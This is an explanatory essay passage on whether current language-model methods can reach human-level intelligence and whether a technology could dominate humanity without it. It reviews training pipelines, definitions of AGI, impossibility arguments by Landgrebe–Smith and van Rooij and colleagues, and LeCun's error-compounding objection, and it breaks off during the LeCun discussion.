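# Whether current AI methods can reach human-level intelligence, and whether a technology could dominate humanity without it

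## What the two questions ask

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could learn and perform roughly the range of cognitive tasks that people can. Most current attempts to build one rest on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained first to predict the next piece of text and then to follow instructions and solve tasks. The first question is whether systems built this way can become as intelligent as people. The second is whether a technology could take lasting control of humanity's future without being generally intelligent. It is not obvious that a machine would have to match people's intelligence before it could rule them, or that matching it would be enough, but people often assume both and so treat the two questions as one.

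### How a frontier system is made

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Most frontier models use a transformer, a network design that lets each part of a text draw on information from the other parts. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. Software cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all the text.

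Companies with the strongest models disclose little about how they make them, so open projects give the clearest view. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models along with their data and code. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. Its pretraining covered 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, much of it synthetic. The team then trained it with the same objective on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, while extending the length of text it could take in at once to 512,000 tokens.

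The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program called a verifier scores the outcome, and training shifts the parameters towards whatever led to success. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions this way (for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining questions it cannot answer), merged their parameters into one model, and finished with a round of imitation on worked demonstrations. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) credits DeepSeek-R1 and Tülu 3, two earlier language models, among the work showing that automatically checkable rewards produce strong gains in reasoning. Those gains are mostly in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and it is less clear how well the technique works where no such checker exists. Still, the familiar description of these systems as next-word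 predictors covers only the first stage. K2-Horizon is weaker than the best closed models, but *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, also lists pretraining and reinforcement learning among the methods used.

Developers add two more things after training. They let a model use extra computation on a question, typically by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. They also run it in a harness, the software that supplies inputs, memory and tools. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a harness for tests on freelance work that gave each model a full Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second copy of the model to criticise its drafts.

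The harness can matter as much as the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls, as Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites a study of tool use in which small harness changes reversed the ranking of models. So a claim about what "current AI" can do needs to specify both the model and its harness. It seems fair to count the harness, since people also work with notebooks and computers, though a score achieved with a harness tailored to one test is weaker evidence of general ability.

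### Three claims that share the same words

"Current AI can reach human level" has at least three readings. The strongest is that adding parameters, data and computation to the existing method is enough. A more modest reading is that a few ideas are missing, such as a way to keep learning after deployment, but that they can be added to existing methods. The weakest is only that some machine, built by some method, could do it. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, already made this last claim. As quoted in IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the organisers conjectured that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Evidence against the first reading does not refute the other two.

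Much apparent disagreement comes from people answering different readings of the question. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, George Musser (2026) spoke to three researchers who seem to disagree but could all be right. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because predicting the next word well requires knowledge of the world, which makes everything else possible. That is close to the first reading, although he means generality rather than human level, and he is happy to call even early, barely articulate models general. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet, because it would learn better than people do from less reading. A good enough new idea about how to learn would answer his objection, so he is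 closer to the second reading. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a research field, finds that GPT-6 Astra lacks a creative spark, but he takes the third reading, regarding the human level as "an arbitrary point" that machines will pass.

Some people reject even the weakest claim. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) cites the researcher Tim Dettmers as denying that anyone will reach AGI. Other statements are hard to classify. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a January 2025 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "We know how to build AGI". This sounds like the first reading, but an engineer can know how to build something and still have a few parts to invent.

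The line between the first two readings also changes over time. Having models reason at length before answering was new in 2024 and is now standard. Someone who said in 2023 that bigger pretraining runs would never be enough could therefore turn out to be right even if the methods called "current" in 2026 reach human-level intelligence.

### Four definitions of general intelligence

The target, human-level intelligence or AGI, is also loosely defined. An opinion column in the Taipei Times (2025) collected what prominent people seem to mean by AGI, including thinking like a human in all respects (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind), operating in the physical world (Yann LeCun), and being smarter than the smartest human (Elon Musk). There are four main ways of defining AGI.

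**Breadth of tasks.** Hassabis has also described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" (quoted in Science Friday, *What Is AGI*). *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines breadth formally. Let Q be a probability distribution over tasks and f_M(t) the performance of model M on task t, from 0 to 1. The generality of M is its expected performance, E[f_M(t)], for tasks drawn from Q, so it depends largely on who chooses Q.

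*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten components worth 10% each, with tasks taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the framework behind most modern IQ tests. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks on two components and zero on one, and the paper identifies storing long-term memories as the most serious weakness.

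An average hides a deficit like that. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that in people a severe deficit in one faculty usually impairs the whole, and it varies how heavily the weakest scores count. The arithmetic mean of GPT-5's ten scores is 57%, but their geometric mean, which gives low scores more weight, is zero.

**Economic work.** OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as Fletcher and Khan note. The closest to a direct test is Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which uses 240 real freelance projects that took professionals a mean of 28.9 hours each. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. GPT-5 met this standard on 1.67% of the projects, although it scored more than halfway to an educated adult on the previous measure.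 In July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, Anthropic's Fable 5 had the highest score, at 15.8%.

Part of that rise comes from the harness. GPT-5 had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150 and the more elaborate setup described above. The index also leans towards design, video and audio, and it leaves out physical work and anything that requires talking with a client, so a low score can't be read directly as the share of the economy's work that AI can do.

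**Efficiency of learning.** François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, argues that a high score shows skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data, and that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this standard, using 15 trillion tokens of pretraining counts against the result. Bach's objection also concerns efficiency.

**The common factor.** In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others, and he proposed that a single underlying variable, *g*, explains the pattern. Researchers estimate *g* by computing the correlation between every pair of tests and finding the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation. Its share of the total variation is λ₁ / Σλ, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix and Σλ is the sum of all the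 eigenvalues. In human populations this share is typically 40–60%.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated 19 language models as the test-takers and five benchmarks as the tests, and got 90%. Some of that only reflects newer models being better at everything, and the share fell to 77% once the trend over time was removed. Among models released from September 2024 on, when developers began to specialise in reasoning, it was 64% on a slightly different set of tests. That figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer does not claim to have confirmed a split.

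This does not show that language models are more general than people, because the factor measures how closely abilities move together across a population. A population whose members were bad at everything would have a perfect factor if their abilities rose and fell in fixed proportion. The factor is therefore evidence that progress in language models has been broad, but it does not show how near they are to human level.

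The same machine can count as AGI under one of the four definitions and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based only on task performance. It failed under definitions that require efficient learning or a full psychometric profile like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, and there was too little data on workers replaced to settle it under the economic definition. The individual results may not last, because one author did all the scoring and stronger systems have appeared since. But the results differed because of the definitions, since the evidence was the same for each.

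For the first question, the sensible target is a system that can learn and perform roughly the range of tasks people can. Its ability to do paid work is useful evidence of this, and the common factor is much weaker evidence.

### What dominance means

Musser points out that a system's generality is separate from its capability. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. Power over people is separate from both. A technology dominates humanity when it has lasting power to determine the conditions humanity lives under and people cannot take that power back. This is close to what the researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger call a prepotent technology.

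Dominance is easy to confuse with catastrophe, misuse and loss of autonomy. An engineered plague might kill billions of people and then die out, leaving nothing in control. Dominance could also arrive without mass death. A government that misuses surveillance software to hold its population down is itself the dominant power, and its dominance would end if the government fell. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, IISD's summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, treats misuse as one kind of risk and lists threats to human autonomy separately, under systemic risks. Those threats are closer to dominance, but people can lose some autonomy and regain it.

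The third is dependence, which is harder to distinguish from dominance. Cities depend on electricity, but people can regulate, rebuild or replace the grid. If abandoning a technology became more and more disruptive until nobody could do it, and the technology also determined the conditions people lived under, dependence would have become dominance without any single moment of takeover.

Crossing the two properties gives four combinations.

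| | Dominant | Not dominant |
|---|---|---|
| **Generally intelligent** | A machine that outthinks people in every field and has taken control for good (hypothetical) | A human-level system that people can still correct or switch off (hypothetical, or already here on the loosest definitions) |
| **Not generally intelligent** | Candidates: runaway self-replicators, markets and recommender systems that nobody can leave, a system superhuman in one domain | A pocket calculator, a chess engine |

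The first question is whether current methods can produce human-level intelligence, the top row of the table. If they can, the column is still undecided, because general intelligence alone confers little power. Every human being has it, and hardly any of them control much. The second question is whether any technology could dominate humanity without human-level intelligence, which would put it in the lower left cell. A proof that language models will never match people would not rule this out.

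Brain emulation is another route to the top row, and it does not use current methods. It would copy the structure of a particular human brain into software in enough detail to reproduce its thinking. Success would show that machines can be generally intelligent, but would leave open whether scaled-up language models can. Emulation has no bearing on the second question, which concerns dominance without general intelligence, because an emulated person would already be generally intelligent.

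## Two arguments that human-level machine intelligence is impossible or intractable

Most disputes about current methods depend on test results, which change from month to month, but a few researchers have tried to answer the first question with mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They therefore reject even the weakest claim in the previous section, that some machine built by some method could have it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that an intelligent machine is possible in principle, but claim to have proved that nobody can make one by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

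Both arguments fail, though rising test scores would hardly matter if either worked. They fail for similar reasons. The mathematics in each covers a much wider class of problems than an intelligent machine would have to solve, and such a class can contain impossible problems even if the problem people care about is solvable.

### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith first made their case in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, with a second edition in 2025). The argument runs as follows:

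1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems generate non-ergodic processes, whose past is not a representative sample of their future.
3. Training data, however plentiful, therefore do not represent the situations a machine will meet after training.
4. Computers can only run mathematical models, and nobody can build an adequate model of a process without representative data or equations for it.

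They conclude that no computer will ever reproduce what human intelligence does, and that faster hardware would make no difference because the model would still be missing.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour can be described by explicit equations. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, stays out of equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed space of possible states. They count every organism and all of inanimate nature as complex.

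### Ergodicity and a losing bet with good odds

A process is ergodic, roughly, if watching one instance of it for long enough gives the same averages as watching many instances at once. For the formal definition, let Ω be the set of states a system can be in, μ a probability measure on those states, and T the rule that moves the system forward one step without changing μ. The system is ergodic if every set of states A that T leaves unchanged (T⁻¹(A) = A) has probability 0 or 1. In other words, the states do not divide into separate regions that the system can never leave once it is inside. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that for an ergodic system and any measurement f with a finite average,

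(1/n) Σ f(Tᵏx) → E[f] as n grows, with the sum running from k = 0 to n − 1,

for almost every starting state x. The left side is the time average along a single history. The right side is the ensemble average, taken over all possible states at once. A process is non-ergodic with respect to a measurement if the time average never settles down, or if it has a positive probability of settling on some other value.

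Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters, who works on ergodicity in economics. A gambler repeatedly stakes all their wealth on a fair coin. Heads multiplies it by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The average factor per round is ½(1.5) + ½(0.6) = 1.05, so average wealth across a large crowd grows by 5% a round. But one gambler who plays for a long time will see about as many tails as heads, and a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore √0.9 ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

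The gap widens quickly. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about $131 per dollar staked, while a gambler who gets 50 heads and 50 tails has half a cent. Only about one gambler in seven is ahead, and a few enormous winners pull up the average. The average alone is therefore a very poor guide to what will happen to any one gambler.

A machine learning program picks the function f with the lowest average error on its n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how wrong each answer is. Its developers want low expected error on the data the system will process in use. The standard guarantees that low training error leads to low error in use require both sets of data to come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say this condition is never met for anything involving human intelligence, because situations will always arise that the training data did not cover.

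This is a real problem, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift, but non-ergodicity does not cause it. The gamble's wealth process, for example, is non-ergodic but very easy to learn. Anyone who records a few hundred rounds will find that the two factors are 1.5 and 0.6 and that each comes up about half the time. They can then calculate the crowd's average, the typical gambler's losses and the odds of being ahead after any number of rounds.

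A simpler example shows that ergodicity and predictability are different properties. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and then tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The share of heads settles at 0.9 or 0.1, while the average over all possible runs is 0.5, so the process is non-ergodic. Ten tosses are nearly always enough to tell which coin it is, and after that an observer can predict the next toss with 90% accuracy. Repeated tosses of a fair coin are ergodic, but nobody can predict them better than chance.

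Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble "does not generalise to real complex systems", which they say lack recurrent patterns. Their argument then depends on this claim about patterns, and ergodicity adds little. They would need to show that the situations people deal with lack patterns that a machine could learn. But people's lives contain many recurrent patterns, including grammar, gravity and the habits of their friends.

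If the data in use differ from the training data, the usual theorems no longer guarantee good performance, but they don't show that the system must fail. How well it copes depends on how the new situations differ from the old ones and on what it learned from the old ones.

### Can a network represent intelligence, and can a computer simulate a brain?

Two general results seem to count against any claim of impossibility, and Landgrebe and Smith answer both.

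One is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and Kurt Hornik's group proved in 1989. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error ε > 0, there is a network with a single hidden layer, g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b), that stays within ε of f on the whole set. Here A, b and C contain the adjustable parameters, and σ is a fixed, continuous, non-polynomial function applied to each number separately. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can therefore approximate it to any accuracy.

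Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem only establishes that suitable parameters exist, and does not show that training on finite data will find them. They are right, and this is enough to stop anyone from using the theorem as a proof that AGI is achievable. (Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, also denies that neural networks can reach AGI and regards the theorem as pitched at the wrong level of abstraction.)

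They also object that the theorem concerns a fixed function on a bounded domain, while the world keeps changing and may contain no stable function to approximate. This objection is less convincing, because a fixed rule can handle a changing world if its input includes what has happened so far. The rule "guess whichever side has come up more often" never changes, but it gives different answers for the two coins above. Similarly, a language model with the same parameters produces different replies depending on the conversation so far.

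The other general result is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This is a stronger version of the Church–Turing thesis, the thesis that a Turing machine (an idealised computer) can compute anything a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary Turing machine can't perfectly simulate quantum systems. A brain is a finite physical system, so a computer should be able to simulate it, along with whatever intelligence it has.

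Landgrebe and Smith are materialists about the mind. They point out that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the Hamiltonian and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a model or could take the measurements. That seems correct, so the principle doesn't tell engineers how to build a simulation. But this reply also changes what "impossible" means, because Landgrebe and Smith now accept that simulation in principle is compatible with their thesis and deny only that anyone could ever obtain the model.

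In their last reply, they concede more than they seem to intend. They say that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system and would not be a predictive model of an open environment. But a real brain also follows a single trajectory and cannot fully predict its environment. An exact copy with working senses would be as intelligent as the original, which is all that human-level intelligence requires.

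### Why the argument would rule out people too

People learn from a finite past and then face situations they have never met. If a mismatch between past and future made intelligent behaviour impossible, people could not behave intelligently. Landgrebe and Smith accept that people do, writing that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. They also hold that the brain is purely physical. At least one kind of physical system can therefore cope with a non-ergodic world after finite experience, so the nature of the world can't be what stops machines from doing the same.

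They can still say that the brain copes in some way that no mathematical model captures, and that a computer can only run mathematical models. The argument then depends on whether a machine has to model the brain to match what it does. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, examines this point in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), a critical essay on the book. He distinguishes simulating a system's behaviour, which means computing the same function by any means, from emulating it, which means going through the same internal steps. A pocket calculator simulates a person doing long division without emulating anything in the person's head. According to the book, emulating the human neurocognitive system is the only way to engineer human-level intelligence, but most AI researchers want only the same results. There is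 also no standard brain to emulate, and a machine would count as human-level if it fell anywhere within the range of human ability.

People also build things that they can't fully analyse. Rapaport notes that the book's own examples of complex systems include steam engines and computers, which engineers have long built. Neural networks are an extreme case, because the function that a large language model computes is found by training, not written down by anyone. Training might fail to find a good function, but that is an empirical question.

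Much of the book's case depends on requiring machines to be precise. It says that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine meant to replace people at complex tasks in natural environments, and that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers have never met that standard, and Rapaport suggests asking instead whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. He adds that every model leaves things out, and that an agent that tried to consider everything could not act.

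The book also claims that even approximate models are bound to fail, because their errors grow exponentially. This can be true of a forecast that nobody updates, and it is why weather forecasts become useless after a couple of weeks. But drivers watch the road continually and correct small errors before they grow, and a machine with cameras can do the same. Exponential error growth limits how far ahead an agent can usefully predict, and this limit applies to people as well.

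Rapaport also asks what kind of impossibility the book establishes. The book mainly uses the word in the strict sense that applies to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but they offer no proof like Turing's. They document that known mathematical methods do not fully model complex systems. To rule out new methods, they cite the eminent physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who did not prove that none could work. The argument also depends partly on the book's definition of a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology, and whether the mind fits that definition is what is in dispute.

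### A theorem about learning human behaviour

Van Rooij and colleagues offer a proof. They assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program exists that behaves as people do. They then ask how hard it would be to find such a program by learning from examples. Their fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, works under ideal conditions. Her data contain no errors, she can collect as many examples as she has time for, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

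They describe a situation s as a string of n zeros and ones, so n measures how complex situations can be. A behaviour b is a string of some fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. A distribution D generates pairs of situations and behaviours. The learning problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is then:

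*Given* a size limit K and a way of sampling from D, *find* a program A, with a description no longer than K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), for situations s drawn from D.

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and A has to beat that by a margin of ε(n). This margin can be tiny as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. The same condition applies to δ(n), the chance that the learning method succeeds. The requirement is extremely weak, because Dr Ingenia needs only a small chance of finding a program that is slightly more human-like than random behaviour.

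To show that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It concerns a distribution over strings of n bits, each labeled 0 or 1, where one of two cases is guaranteed to hold. Either some efficient program of size at most k predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than a negligible margin of 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The task is to determine which case holds. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, even though the two cases are very different.

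The proof then proceeds by contradiction. Suppose someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance in this way:

1. Treat the bit strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K = k.
2. Run the learning method on samples, and test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times (though not exponentially many) and keep the program that scores best.
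4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, the learning method will eventually find a program that beats chance, because that is what solving AI-by-Learning means. If no small program beats chance, nothing the method produces will pass the test. The procedure would therefore quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so the fast learning method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

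A method is tractable if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³, and a problem is intractable if no tractable method solves it. The theorem establishes that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems are intractable, though nobody has proved it. With the best known methods, the number of steps typically grows exponentially with n. The table compares the two kinds of growth on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

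| Input size n | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | about 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

In the exponential case, a computer a thousand times faster would raise the largest manageable n by only about ten. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore think we can learn nothing about human-level situations from progress on simple ones. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human in casual use but not under careful testing.

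An intractability result also means only that no single method is fast on every instance of a problem. Particular instances, or whole families of them, can still be easy. For example, finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard in general, but software routinely finds optimal routes through large numbers of real cities.

### Which distribution is the theorem about?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) of the University of Toronto identifies the step where this limit undermines the argument, which is the use of the letter D for two different things. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof D can be any distribution, because the learning method has to work on whatever strings and labels Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. The proof therefore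 shows only that no fast method can learn every distribution. Leslie Valiant had already shown in 1984 that some functions are not learnable, and AI research does not need a method that learns everything.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes they look at have edges, surfaces and objects. A learning method can exploit such regularities through its built-in leanings, which researchers call its inductive bias. Convolutional networks, for example, look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, which appears to be why they learn so easily from photographs. Although no bias is better than any other on an arbitrary problem, the right one can make a particular problem much easier to learn.

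Guerzhoy also shows that every step of the proof still works if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection used to test image recognition. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012.

A more basic problem than the missing assumption is that NP-hardness can't be a property of the human distribution alone, which is the one that matters. Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem over all of its instances, because any single instance can be solved quickly by a program with the answer already written into it. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a program for human behaviour exists, so a "method" that simply printed that program would solve the problem for the human distribution at once. Nobody has this program, so the method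 is of no practical help. A repaired theorem would still have to define a whole family of human-like distributions and show that learning is hard across the family.

One could try to repair the argument by claiming that human behaviour is almost arbitrary after all. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that people can handle an unbounded range of situations, and that with pen and paper a person can in principle compute anything computable. A record of human behaviour might then include the outputs of programs of every kind, some of them unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people execute arbitrary programs, because their working memory is small, and adds that those who use pen and paper leave intermediate steps that a learner could study. Some human behaviour is certainly unlearnable. If people encrypt messages with secret random keys that they use only once, no machine can learn to predict the encrypted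 text. But no human observer could either, so failing at this doesn't make a machine less intelligent than a person.

Children are another difficulty for the theorem. *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* (Adolfi, van de Braak and Woensdregt, 2024) states that natural and artificial minds have limited resources for computation, so a plausible theory cannot credit them with abilities that no efficient procedure could produce. This constraint, which van Rooij also defends, applies to learning. Every child learns to behave like the people around it within about twenty years, using one brain. A child starts with a great deal of structure inherited from evolution, but Dr Ingenia may use any method, including one that starts with just as much. If thinking is computation, as the theorem assumes, childhood is an efficient method of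 learning human behaviour, and it remains open whether engineers can find another.

Van Rooij and her co-author Olivia Guest have since repeated the claim in stronger terms. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article for psychologists, they write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" through machine learning. They cite the theorem as established and do not address the objection about the distribution. They accept that AI systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks" but deny that any system can do so across all domains. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is achievable. People may never find the right inductive biases, but that would be a fact about engineering, and no theorem establishes it.

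### Systems that already do what the arguments forbid

Landgrebe and Smith's argument implies that machines will fail at anything their training did not cover, and they predict that tests with hidden and continually renewed tasks will show that machines cannot "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this prediction has already failed. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens, while K2-Horizon, the open model described earlier, was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. Almost every long message a user types is absent from the model's training data, and language models routinely answer such messages.

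A fairer reading is that machines will fail at new kinds of task. The evidence on this is mixed, but it doesn't suggest that success is impossible. The best models now do fairly well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and they complete some of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index acceptably. Landgrebe and Smith are right that leaked answers and faulty questions have inflated some well-known scores, but they also acknowledge that models make measurable but smaller gains on tests designed to prevent this. None of these results amounts to human-level intelligence. Still, if non-ergodicity set a limit, we should be able to say roughly where it lies, and nothing in the argument explains why a machine could handle some new games and not the rest.

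The Ingenia Theorem would rule out much more, because its standard is so low. If it applied to human behaviour, no practical method could produce a program that was even slightly more human-like than chance in complex situations. Answering a question in writing is human behaviour, and ordinary chatbots give sensible answers most of the time, whereas a random string of fifty words almost never would. Van Rooij and colleagues would reply that the errors become overwhelming as situations grow more complex. But the theorem concerns what happens as n grows without limit, and people face only situations of finite size. A problem can be NP-hard and still be manageable at every size people encounter. K2-Horizon can already take in the equivalent of several novels at once.

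The theorem is also about imitation, and a machine can match people's abilities without behaving as they do. Chess engines beat every human player and make some moves that no human would choose. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching a correct answer, even if a person would have reached it differently. So even if the theorem were repaired, with a precise definition of human behaviour and a proof that it is hard to learn, machines might still become as capable as people without imitating them.

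## Yann LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, when he left to found AMI Labs. Unlike the researchers in the previous section, he expects machines to reach human-level intelligence, but he denies that language models will get there. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", he said before leaving Meta, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Taken literally, this contradicts only the strongest version of the view that current methods can reach human-level intelligence, which is that more parameters, data and computation are enough.

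LeCun's three main objections to language models are that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time, that text is a poor guide to the physical world, and that people learn from far less experience than these models need. His alternative is also a neural network, so an objection that applies to all neural networks is no reason to prefer it over language models.

### Do errors compound?

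A language model is autoregressive, which means that it produces one token at a time and treats what it has already written as input for the next. LeCun supposes that each new token has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and that nothing written later can bring it back. If the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ,

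which falls exponentially towards zero as n grows. He presented the argument at New York University with the verdict that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed", as PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports.

The table shows the formula's results for a model with a 1% error rate, and for the same model with a checking step that repairs 95% of its errors, which lowers the effective rate to 0.05%.

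| Steps | No checking (e = 0.01) | 95% of errors repaired (e = 0.0005) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 61% |
| 10,000 | effectively zero | 0.7% |

Checking makes an enormous difference at 1,000 steps, but it only lets the model run about twenty times as long before it fails. LeCun accepts that training can reduce e, but argues that training can't reduce it to zero, so a long enough answer will still go wrong.

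Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, replies that the algebra is correct but depends on three assumptions: the error rate is constant, the errors are independent, and no error can be undone. If errors can be undone, the curve levels off. Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a model that has gone wrong recovers with probability r. After many steps, the probability that it is on track settles at r/(r + e), which is about 95% when e = 0.01 and r = 0.2. In the table, by contrast, one error in twenty was permanent. Writing a proof with a program that checks every step is close to the case where errors can be undone, because the program rejects an invalid step and the model can try another. Miranda proposes fitting both curves to real systems but reports no results.

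Independence means that an error at one step makes an error at another step neither more nor less likely. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) points out in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Without independence, a model could get every step wrong on one task in a hundred and make no errors on the others. Its average error rate would be 1% per step, but it would complete 99% of its tasks, however long they were.

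Some tokens also matter more than others. Drawing on earlier studies, *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carry a 1% risk of error and the rest are safe, the answer is correct about 40% of the time. Accuracy still falls exponentially if the number of risky tokens grows in proportion to the answer's length. Arbuzov and colleagues think the number grows more slowly but have not measured it.

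Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the assumptions with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models needed no plan or outside knowledge, so they could fail only by carrying out the steps incorrectly. Most were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of the group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the conversation history, the models, including the larger ones, made more errors afterwards.

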